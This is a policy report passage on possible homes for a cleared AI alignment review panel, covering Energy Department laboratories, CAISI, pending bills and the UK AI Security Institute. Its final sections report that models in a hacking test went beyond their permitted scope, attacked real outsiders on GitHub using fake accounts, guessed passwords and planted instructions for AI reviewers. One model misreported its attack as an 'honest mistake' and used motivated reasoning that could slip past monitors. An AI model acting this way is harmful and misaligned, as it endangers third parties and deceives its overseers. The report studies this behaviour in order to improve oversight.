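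The laboratories also have computers for classified work, which are hard to find elsewhere. In June 2026 the NNSA announced a cloud service for secret nuclear weapons data (NNSA 2026), and in July it presented plans for two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision (NNSA 2026). Alignment researchers could use such machines to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities. They may need to retrain the model and run it thousands of times, which an ordinary user's account does not allow.

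The Energy Department grants its own clearances, so it could clear panel members without waiting for the Pentagon. Its Q clearance roughly corresponds to Top Secret and its L clearance to Secret. Members who wanted to read intelligence reports would still need approval from the agencies that own them.

Companies, universities and non-profits run nearly all the laboratories under contract, and most of the laboratories are federally funded research and development centers. Most laboratory scientists are therefore not federal employees, and they often also do work for other agencies. This gives them some independence from the department's leaders, but it is limited because the department still pays most of the bills and decides whether to renew each contract.

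### What they already do on AI

In 2024 Anthropic put a version of Claude into a Top Secret environment so that NNSA could test whether it would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Axios covered the project that November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. An Anthropic official later told WIRED, in an article excerpted in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, that NNSA had kept testing successive Claude models in its secure cloud and sending the company feedback. By August 2025 the company, NNSA and the laboratories were also building a tool to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

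These tests concern misuse, where a model might help a person who wants something dangerous. A model could pass all of them and still deceive its operators. But the same procedure would suit alignment work. A developer brings its model to a secret network, experts test it with material the developer isn't allowed to see, and the developer learns enough to fix any fault.

The *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, which President Biden issued in October 2024, gave NNSA 120 days to start developing a capability for rapid nuclear and radiological testing of AI models, including tests with secret weapons data. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum in June 2026. The tests may well continue, but published policy no longer requires them.

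In NSPM-11 the White House gave the Energy Secretary mostly shared duties. The Secretary helps plan secure computing, form security partnerships with AI companies, and set up exchanges of data and models among agencies. The Secretary leads only one task, applying AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, the department's program of AI for science. The Secretary is not among the officials who write the standard testing methods, which is odd given the laboratories' experience.

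### The TRAINS taskforce

The laboratories also belong to the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which was set up in November 2024 by the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (which became CAISI in 2025). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments on subjects such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking and critical infrastructure.

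The published list of subjects ends with "and more", so it doesn't exclude alignment, but the emphasis is on misuse. When Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) joined, Jessica Baweja, one of its two representatives, said the laboratory could help determine whether people could use the models "for harmful activities" (PNNL, 2024).

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, but it does not seem to have published findings that would let outsiders judge its work. Its chair, CAISI, has since come under pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the center, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

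TRAINS brings together government and laboratory staff, so it could not replace a panel of outsiders, but it could make good use of one. If a laboratory noticed while testing a model on chemical weapons that the model was deliberately giving weak answers, the taskforce could ask the panel whether the same behavior had distorted other agencies' results.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed giving the Energy Department much more power over AI developers. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require the department to start an evaluation program within 90 days of enactment. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over material that could include the model's code, training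 data and weights (the numbers it learns in training). A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill requires developers to take part in testing but sets no pass mark. A developer could still release a model that did terribly, though the department would have told the developer about the risks and could tell Congress.

Under the program, the department would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss-of-control scenarios and "scheming behavior". The definition of scheming matches a concern of alignment researchers, that a system will deceive its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its real capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism.

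The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is much looser. It covers a system that subverts oversight and one that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, the quoted phrase would include a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500. The department would have to grade incidents by severity, or its statistics would be nearly useless. Outside experts could help define the grades.

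It is less clear how the bill would apply to models that companies use only internally. The bill defines deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, so the ban on release would not affect them. The duty to take part might still apply, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run for a model meant for commerce.

The bill would allow a standing advisory panel but does not provide for one. "To the extent feasible", the program would arrange classified assessments by independent third parties, as well as blind evaluations. The Energy Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The program would draw up options, up to and including nationalization, for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress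 renewed it.

The bill's prospects look poor. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action since the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the same day. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, had joined as a cosponsor in March. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the committee to consider the bill, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. The bill also provides no new funding. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the senators would then have to reintroduce it.

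A narrower bill followed in the House in July 2026. The U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would have NNSA run a seven-year program on AI and nuclear risks. It would apply to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The program's tests would look for deceptive behavior as well as leaks of nuclear information. The incidents that Deseret News (2026) lists from the bill include scheming related to nuclear weapons or facilities and "loss of control" of nuclear weapons, materials or facilities, rather than of the AI.

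### A limit on the weapons laboratories' money

The House bill's nuclear focus fits a restriction in the fiscal 2026 defense act. Under the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* (2025), NNSA may spend money on AI research, programs and computers only to support its own "nuclear security missions". NNSA could therefore pay for a panel on AI in nuclear work, but probably not for a study of whether an Army planning assistant obeys its users.

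Congress allowed two alternatives. Another part of the Energy Department, or another agency, may set up a lasting program on AI for national security. The weapons laboratories may also lend their staff and machines to such a program if the program belongs to a body outside the department, pays the full cost (including infrastructure and utilities) and does not interfere with nuclear work. So a panel that used Livermore's classified computers for general alignment studies would need a customer such as the Defense Department or an intelligence agency.

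That may be awkward for the Hawley–Blumenthal program, which would be inside the Energy Department. The explicit permission to use the weapons laboratories does not cover the program, so Congress would be wise to add one that does.

### How the weapons laboratories check each other

The weapons laboratories have long had to vouch for systems they can't fully test. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and in 1995 the President ordered a yearly assessment of whether the stockpile was still safe and reliable without it, according to GAO.

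The law on these assessments, which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes two kinds of rival review. A "dual validation team" consists of weapons experts from a laboratory not responsible for the warhead. It gets all the data from inspections and past underground tests, makes its own calculations and pursues its own experiments. Each laboratory director must also use a "red team", with members from both other laboratories, to review the assessments.

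Applied to alignment, the process might begin with Livermore examining a coding agent for an intelligence agency and finding no sign of sabotage. Los Alamos would then receive the same model and logs but choose its own methods. If Livermore had mainly watched what the agent did, Los Alamos might look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Either laboratory could also secretly train a fault into a copy of the model and see whether the other found it. This would be particularly useful because there is no accepted test for alignment, and a failed search would expose a weak method before an agency relied on it.

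Rival teams would work less well for AI than for warheads. The weapons laboratories share a well-tested body of physics and the records of more than a thousand nuclear tests. Two alignment teams have nothing comparable to check their answers against, so they could agree and both be wrong. A warhead also stays in service for decades, while a model may be obsolete before a yearly review is finished. And the laboratories designed the warheads themselves, but AI models are designed by companies that may not share how they did it. Rival review would still be worth doing for the models that agencies trust most, if the second team could finish in weeks.

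Placing the body with the laboratories would not solve the problem of independence, because all three depend on NNSA. Congress once addressed this problem with a panel of private citizens with expertise in nuclear weapons, who reviewed each year how the laboratory directors certified the stockpile, according to a statutory note reproduced by CustomsMobile. A federally funded research and development center set the panel's procedures and handled the selection of its chairman. The panel told Congress that the inspection and certification of warheads could be much stronger. An alignment panel could review the laboratories' AI tests in the same way.

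### Physicists and their suppliers

The laboratories' scientific strength is mostly in fields other than AI alignment. Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* that Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects in the $5 billion Genesis Mission, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, points out that Livermore works almost entirely for NNSA. The laboratories do employ AI researchers, and physicists who assess warheads without detonating them have useful habits of mind. But knowing how plutonium ages is not much help in determining a language model's goals, so most of the panel's alignment expertise would have to come from outside.

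The laboratories also depend on the industry they would be examining. Amazon Web Services worked with NNSA on its secret cloud, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, whose models NNSA tests. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build Mission and Vision with Nvidia technology. These ties do not imply that a laboratory would hide a bad result. The more practical difficulty is that developers now take part voluntarily, so a company that disliked a panel's findings could decline to submit its next model.

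The laboratories are becoming heavy users of AI. Scientific American describes plans for Genesis to search the department's archives, including results from classified weapons tests, and to develop a system that helps schedule experiments and steer them as they run. A laboratory that hosted the panel would sometimes be judging its own tools, as the Pentagon would, though on a smaller scale. But the laboratory has the original test records, so the panel could check the AI's summaries against them.

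### When findings are "born secret"

Most classified government information is secret because an official classified it. But under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates it, and stays so until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

The rule could apply to a model's output even if the model never had access to a secret. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that nuclear information a model pieces together from public sources would very probably count as Restricted Data. Its main precedent is *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case in which the government temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court has settled how far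 the rule extends.

For an alignment panel, the effect would depend on the evidence. Suppose a model working on warhead simulations hides its mistakes. The logs would contain weapons data, and both the logs and the panel's notes on them would start out secret. The general finding, that the model hides mistakes near a deadline, contains no weapons data, so the panel might be able to publish it after a government reviewer had checked it. But if the proof depended on showing that the model knew the right answer, the panel might have to keep the proof secret, and other researchers would have to accept the finding without seeing it.

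The panel could avoid much of this by using substitutes for weapons data. A simulated bridge works just as well as a simulated warhead for studying whether a model sabotages engineering software. A few members could handle the cases that require weapons data, while the rest work under ordinary secrecy rules.

### A shared panel at one laboratory

The best fit is probably a panel that one weapons laboratory hosts and several outside agencies pay for. The laboratory would supply clearances, secure rooms and computers, and the members would come mainly from universities and non-profits. The Defense Department and at least one intelligence agency could share the cost. That would satisfy the limit on NNSA's money and make it harder for a single unhappy sponsor to close the panel. NNSA could pay separately for nuclear studies. It stepped in to support JASON when the Pentagon tried to drop the group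 in 2019.

All sponsors should get every report at the same time, so that none could quietly shelve a finding about a model the others also use. For the most serious findings, the panel could ask a second laboratory to repeat the work.

The panel would have the most difficulty getting evidence, since most of the relevant logs belong to other agencies. The exchanges of data and models that the White House ordered in NSPM-11 could help, because the Energy Secretary is one of the four officials responsible for setting them up. The sponsors would need to give the panel written permission to use those exchanges. Otherwise it would see only the models and logs that each agency chose to send.

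## Could it sit in a civilian AI standards institute?

A civilian host would have even less access to the military's logs than an Energy Department laboratory would. The main candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. It has agreements with the leading developers, and OpenAI and others in the industry want it to do more. But in late 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its results. Several plans would enlarge the center or replace it with something stronger, but none seems to provide for a cleared panel of outside alignment experts.

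### A small office with a temporary head

CAISI, now called CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to Horizon, it has a mandate to lead evaluations of AI capabilities that matter to national security, including hacking and biology. It also tests foreign models, such as those from China's DeepSeek. American developers submit their models voluntarily, so the center can test only what they agree to share. The mandate could include alignment work, since a model that hides its abilities would make a hacking test unreliable, but most of the center's work concerns capabilities rather than alignment.

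The center has a budget of $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). There seems to be no reliable public count of its staff. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, the whole budget would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computers. A panel as expensive as the Pentagon's new science board would use about 70 percent of the budget.

The leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

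The White House gave CAISI little to do in its June directives. Executive Order 14409 makes NIST one of several bodies to consult on the secret hacking benchmark, and NSPM-11 does not mention the Commerce Department. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a week after the order, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on the models it reviews while the government put the order into effect. The reports had not resumed by November.

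The Commerce Department kept some role, however. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July only after negotiations and testing with the department. ABC News reports that some people argue the center's informal reporting line to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. That could well be true, but the reporting line would not make a panel there more independent.

### The CAISI+ proposal

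The Federation of American Scientists has the most detailed plan for a larger civilian institute, which it calls "CAISI+". The institute would stay in the Commerce Department and have three main functions. It would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and for "adversarial behavior or goals", such as deception and power-seeking. It would do and fund research on alignment, control and security. In an emergency, it would give the President and the National Security Council a rapid assessment of the danger.

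The emergency role is the most ambitious part. By law, the director would be the President's principal adviser on AI risks, and could submit warnings to the President's Daily Brief, the daily intelligence summary, and call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. These are unusual powers for the head of an office in a standards agency, and a White House with its own AI team would probably resist them.

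Some tests for deception and hidden abilities require a copy of the model's weights, which foreign spies would want to steal. The federation proposes a core facility cut off from outside networks and built to withstand attacks by hostile governments. It concludes that the risk of theft would be unacceptable if the institute held weights anywhere less secure. The facility would have perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Less sensitive tests could run on the Energy Department's machines.

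Setting all this up would cost $155–275 million, and running it would cost $67–155 million a year, roughly seven to fifteen times CAISI's current budget. The institute would have 80 to 150 technical staff. Congress would authorize it for five years at first. The Government Accountability Office would review it after three years, and the National Academies would study its scientific rigor.

The federation is a non-profit with no AI product to sell, but the memo came out of a fellowship for promoting AI safety policies, and its author had a strong incentive to stress the gravest risks. The cost ranges are wide, and the federation calls them initial estimates. The schedule has also slipped badly. The institute was supposed to reach full capacity by early 2027, but CAISI still had $10 million a year in November 2026.

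CAISI+ would be a government office with its own staff, so an advisory panel would be an addition to the plan, but it would fit in well. Its members could use the secure facility and criticize the institute's tests every few months instead of leaving that to a review in the third year.

### Two plans from AI companies

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal framework, came out on June 2, the day President Trump signed the executive order. It would make CAISI the government's primary institution for frontier AI safety, with a permanent legal basis and a director who reports to a Cabinet-level official. OpenAI favors a civilian evaluator for the sake of accountability. It wants elected governments to set the rules, with public transparency and independent oversight, which a secret review cannot easily provide. OpenAI also accepts that a civilian institute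 would need help with classified information, so the blueprint would have the national security agencies lend staff and data, and give CAISI access to classified computers.

Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That might happen often with the center's present budget, though OpenAI says new duties should come only with the staff and money to perform them.

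Two other parts of the blueprint would help an alignment panel. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine the leading developers, including the powerful models they use internally, which the White House's August framework could miss. Federal agencies could use frontier systems only if those systems had undergone a recognized safety evaluation, which would give a civilian institute some influence over what the Pentagon buys.

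OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result, because it would face one federal evaluator with no veto, and the federal law would override state laws on the same risks. But the blueprint also calls for annual audits, incident reports and enforceable penalties, which a company would not seek purely for its own convenience.

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body outside the government. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes a standards organization modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release to be tested for hacking, biological and "deception" capabilities. If the tests proved reliable, passing them could become a condition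 of entering the American market. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

Most of the board would be independent, and its members would include winners of the Turing Award (computer science's highest honor), other experts, and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Industry money could pay for much better staff than CAISI can afford, but it would also make the watchdog dependent on the companies it tests, and Google would be one of the largest. The rules would also cover open models, which might burden some of Google's competitors. An independent majority on the board would reduce these problems, as long as the companies could not cut the budget after a bad result.

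Neither company's plan covers what happens to a model after an agency puts it on a classified network. Hassabis's proposed watchdog would have particular trouble finding out, because a private body would need a government sponsor for its clearances and an assignment that justified access to each file.

### What Congress might change

Two related texts in the House would give the Commerce Department a bigger role. The first, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is a discussion draft released in June by Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat. It would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, within the range the Federation of American Scientists suggested for running costs. The center could do its own studies of the risks of advanced AI. Its director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send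 recommendations directly to the National Security Council.

These provisions would make CAISI much harder to ignore, but the section on the center would expire three years after enactment. CAISI also could not publish information from a company without its consent, so a developer might be able to keep an embarrassing result private. CAISI would have to consult the Defense Department and intelligence agencies on its evaluations, but the section gives it no right to their records.

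The second text, Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), turns one part of the draft into a bill. It would give most of the powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint, and it doesn't name CAISI. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including loss of control and some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. At least every six months, the largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside organizations to assess how they handle catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally.

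The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones 90 days at a time. Nobody else in the government, including the President, could restrict a developer's model on that ground by other means. Commerce, which the White House left out of NSPM-11, would then hold the main emergency power over frontier AI.

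A short clause on confidential deployments could matter most for secret uses of AI. A developer normally has to publish a report when it deploys a new model. If the deployment is confidential for national security reasons, the developer can delay publication but must send the report to the Under Secretary by the time deployment begins. A civilian official would therefore learn that the model was going into secret use and could read the developer's risk assessments. The report would not show how the model behaved afterward.

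The bill is weaker once a model is on a government network. Like the earlier draft, it excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. If an Army unit lawfully used a model that then escaped its control, lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applied. Loss of control is a reportable incident in its own right, but the developer may never see the logs it would need to know about it.

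The bill allows expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, but their stated role is to advise on licenses for the assessors. Congress would need to widen that role before a panel could study models at the Pentagon. LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, the day it was introduced. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

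### Trust without access

Developers would probably be more open with a civilian institute than with a spy agency or a military customer. In a June letter protesting the halt in publication, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) called NIST's experts a "trusted resource" for leading AI companies, and the Federation of American Scientists says CAISI has strong credibility in industry. Both were arguing for the center, and there does not seem to be a survey of developers to check their claims against. But the companies have shared models with CAISI without any legal duty to do so, which supports their view.

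The case for a civilian institute is simpler for academics, because they need to publish. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects to leaving judgments about powerful AI to an intelligence agency whose culture is "built around secrecy". Before June, CAISI had published its evaluations of DeepSeek's models, including the security flaws it found, and other researchers could use the results. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible and to have it work with the NSA rather than give way to it.

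The halt shows that that habit is weak protection. The administration stopped the reports just by instructing that they stop, and it could have stopped those of a panel at CAISI the same way. A legal duty to publish an unclassified summary of each study would be harder to set aside.

Lack of access is a more serious problem, because CAISI has no authority over the agencies that use AI in secret. The TRAINS taskforce, which it chairs, helps with joint tests but does not require agencies to hand over the records of a model that has misbehaved.

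### A cleared panel by agreement

An agreement between the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence could improve access. CAISI would choose about a dozen alignment researchers and obtain a charter for them under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Defense Department would sponsor their clearances. They would study commercial models at CAISI and secret material at an Energy Department laboratory.

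Suppose a developer tells CAISI that its newest agent sometimes reports safety checks it never ran. The panel reproduces the fault in the commercial version within a week. It then wants to know whether the Army, which uses the same agent on a secret network to plan fuel deliveries, has the same problem.

The panel might not even know that the Army has the model. The agreement would have to include a regularly updated list of frontier models in secret use, or Congress would have to pass something like the FRONTIER Act's clause on confidential deployments.

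The next obstacle would be need-to-know. The Army could object that the members have clearances but no assignment to study its fuel planning. To prevent this, the agreement could state that a written request from CAISI's director counts as an assignment for any model on the list.

Even a cooperative Army office might send the wrong evidence. If the office picked 200 logs out of 50,000 and three of them showed the fault, the panel could not estimate how common the fault was, because the office might have chosen the cleanest or the most suspicious logs. The panel would need to draw its own random sample. It would also need to see the fuel records, since a log entry marking a check as complete looks the same whether or not the check took place.

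The Army's copy of the model could differ from the commercial one. If a contractor had retrained it on secret data, the panel would learn little about it from a week of tests at CAISI and would have to examine the retrained copy on a classified computer. The panel would need permission from the Army and probably from the developer to do that.

If the Army refused at any of these points, CAISI's director could do little about it. The Secretary of Commerce could appeal to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, but two of its four leaders come from the intelligence community and the Pentagon. The agreement could at least require an agency to put any refusal in writing within 15 days and send a copy to the congressional committees that oversee it. An agency could still withdraw from the agreement after an unwelcome report, so the right of access would be much safer in a statute. The FRONTIER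 Act's sponsors could add that right if they reintroduce the bill.

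## What can be learned from the UK AI Security Institute?

Britain already has much of what CAISI's supporters want for the United States: a civilian office with a large technical staff, a record of testing frontier models before release, and working ties to the intelligence agencies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) employs its own researchers and runs its own tests, so it is not an advisory body. But it studies alignment more openly than any American agency does, and a test that went wrong in July 2026 left an unusually full public record.

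### From taskforce to institute

The institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce on frontier AI. The taskforce's advisory board included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency) and a deputy national security adviser. It was probably the nearest British precedent for a cleared advisory body on alignment, although it is unclear whether the researchers saw any secret material.

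In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its publications and announcements, records 23 new researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024. In 2025 the institute told job applicants that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, roughly eight or nine times CAISI's budget.

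Ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It is still a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no statute of its own, so ministers could redirect it again without asking Parliament. The institute has published more on alignment since the name change than before.

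### Secret partners

Only some of the institute's staff need high clearances. In its job advertisements, the institute has required a basic security check for every post, strongly preferred people who could pass a counter-terrorism check, and said that some roles may need higher clearance. An American panel could similarly let uncleared members work on commercial models while a smaller group handled secret files.

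Several of the institute's partners do secret work. It has published research with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The institute's director, Adam Beaumont, used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer. When the government renamed the institute, it announced a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Defence Ministry's research arm, to assess the risks of frontier AI. The government seems to have published little about how these partnerships work day to day.

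Developers also share their own secrets with the institute. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes what Anthropic said it was sharing in September 2025: models at several stages of development, versions never released to the public, and internal security information. The testers looked for ways around Anthropic's safeguards, and the company changed the safeguards based on what they found. Full details of such findings would help attackers, so developers and governments may see more than the public. The institute's first technical results, in May 2024, identified the models by color instead of by name.

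None of the institute's listed publications is about a model used on a classified British network. The institute may do such studies without announcing them, but its public record mostly shows that a civilian body can get confidential information from companies, which is easier than getting classified information from the military.

### Open research on alignment

The institute sets its own research priorities within the direction ministers give it, and it has used that freedom to study loss of control in some depth. In November 2025 it published alignment tests of three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) sets out methods for testing whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. Other teams have compared ten ways of catching a model that deliberately underperforms, and have attacked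 the monitoring systems AI companies use internally.

A result from April 2026 is relevant to anyone who plans to use AI agents near secrets. The institute's engineers placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and took some precautions to hide where it was. The agent still worked out which organization was running it, who one of its human operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

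The institute also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which announced grants to 60 projects in February 2026, after new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of tests. An American panel that met for a few weeks a year could not produce a similar report, but it could advise on which projects to fund.

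### The July 2026 test

The test that went wrong was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an AI agent tries to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute was comparing two such networks and ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

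On the morning of July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Reviewers soon found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes in detail what the model did. It first tried permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that its target obtained software from GitHub, and chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press for approval. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The model called the problem an "honest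 mistake", appeared to fix it, and then tried to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never accepted the change, and the model kept trying until it reached its usage limit.

The institute disclosed the incident publicly on August 4, a week after the alert. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, helped remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted other people affected.

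The institute had given the agents the internet access they used, so they had not escaped from a sandbox. Nobody had told them not to use it against real people. In some runs, mistaken instructions also implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies".

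The institute had already reported on July 21 that models cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but it should have been a warning that agents would look for routes their testers had not intended.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. A reviewer who examined each run separately could easily have missed the connection. An advisory body should therefore ask for all the logs from a set of runs, including the ones that look normal.

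The institute then scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar cases, iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute also promised to monitor tests live and said it would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

### Why the model did it

In August the institute could not say whether Mythos 5 had understood that its victims were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which the institute published on October 23, returned to that question.

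When the record of an agent's task grows too long for the model to process, software replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. In their main experiment, the researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person, unconnected to the test, and that the internet was real. They then either let the model carry on in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

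After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually answer that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers finally added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they compared also attacked frequently in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would cause harm. (The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it so often suspected a simulation.)

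An agency that checks a model by questioning it could miss violations, because a model may state the rules correctly and then break them in the middle of a long task. An alignment panel would need to see logs of the model performing tasks, and preferably rerun those tasks with changes, as the institute did.

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often justified itself with bad arguments. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant in the project that the maintainer must be an AI agent planted by the testers, but a human programmer who used the assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and described the pattern as "motivated reasoning", because every one favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

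The pattern could defeat a common safeguard, monitoring systems that check a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent. If the model's reasoning has led it to treat its victim as imaginary, that reasoning may look innocent. Anthropic had concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason.

### Two explanations for the improvement

The institute next built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The rate was much lower for Anthropic's later models, at 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

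Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as the institute's investigation. Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and confirmed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic also examined the eight runs other than the main one. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code. The model also published a fake payment page to spread malware.

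Anthropic suggested that the newer models may have behaved better because of improved alignment training, but the institute could not rule out that they had recognized a test of alignment and behaved accordingly. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 percent of the simulated challenges, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

Other results for Mythos 5.1 partly support the institute's caution. The model almost never delivered an attack in the 100 new challenges, but it frequently continued the attack when researchers placed it in the replayed July incident. In separate simulations that Ticong describes, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. All three tests may be sound, since they measured different situations. But an official who saw only the 0.3 percent figure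 would be badly misled about how safe the model was. A part-time panel could do a good job of explaining such discrepancies.

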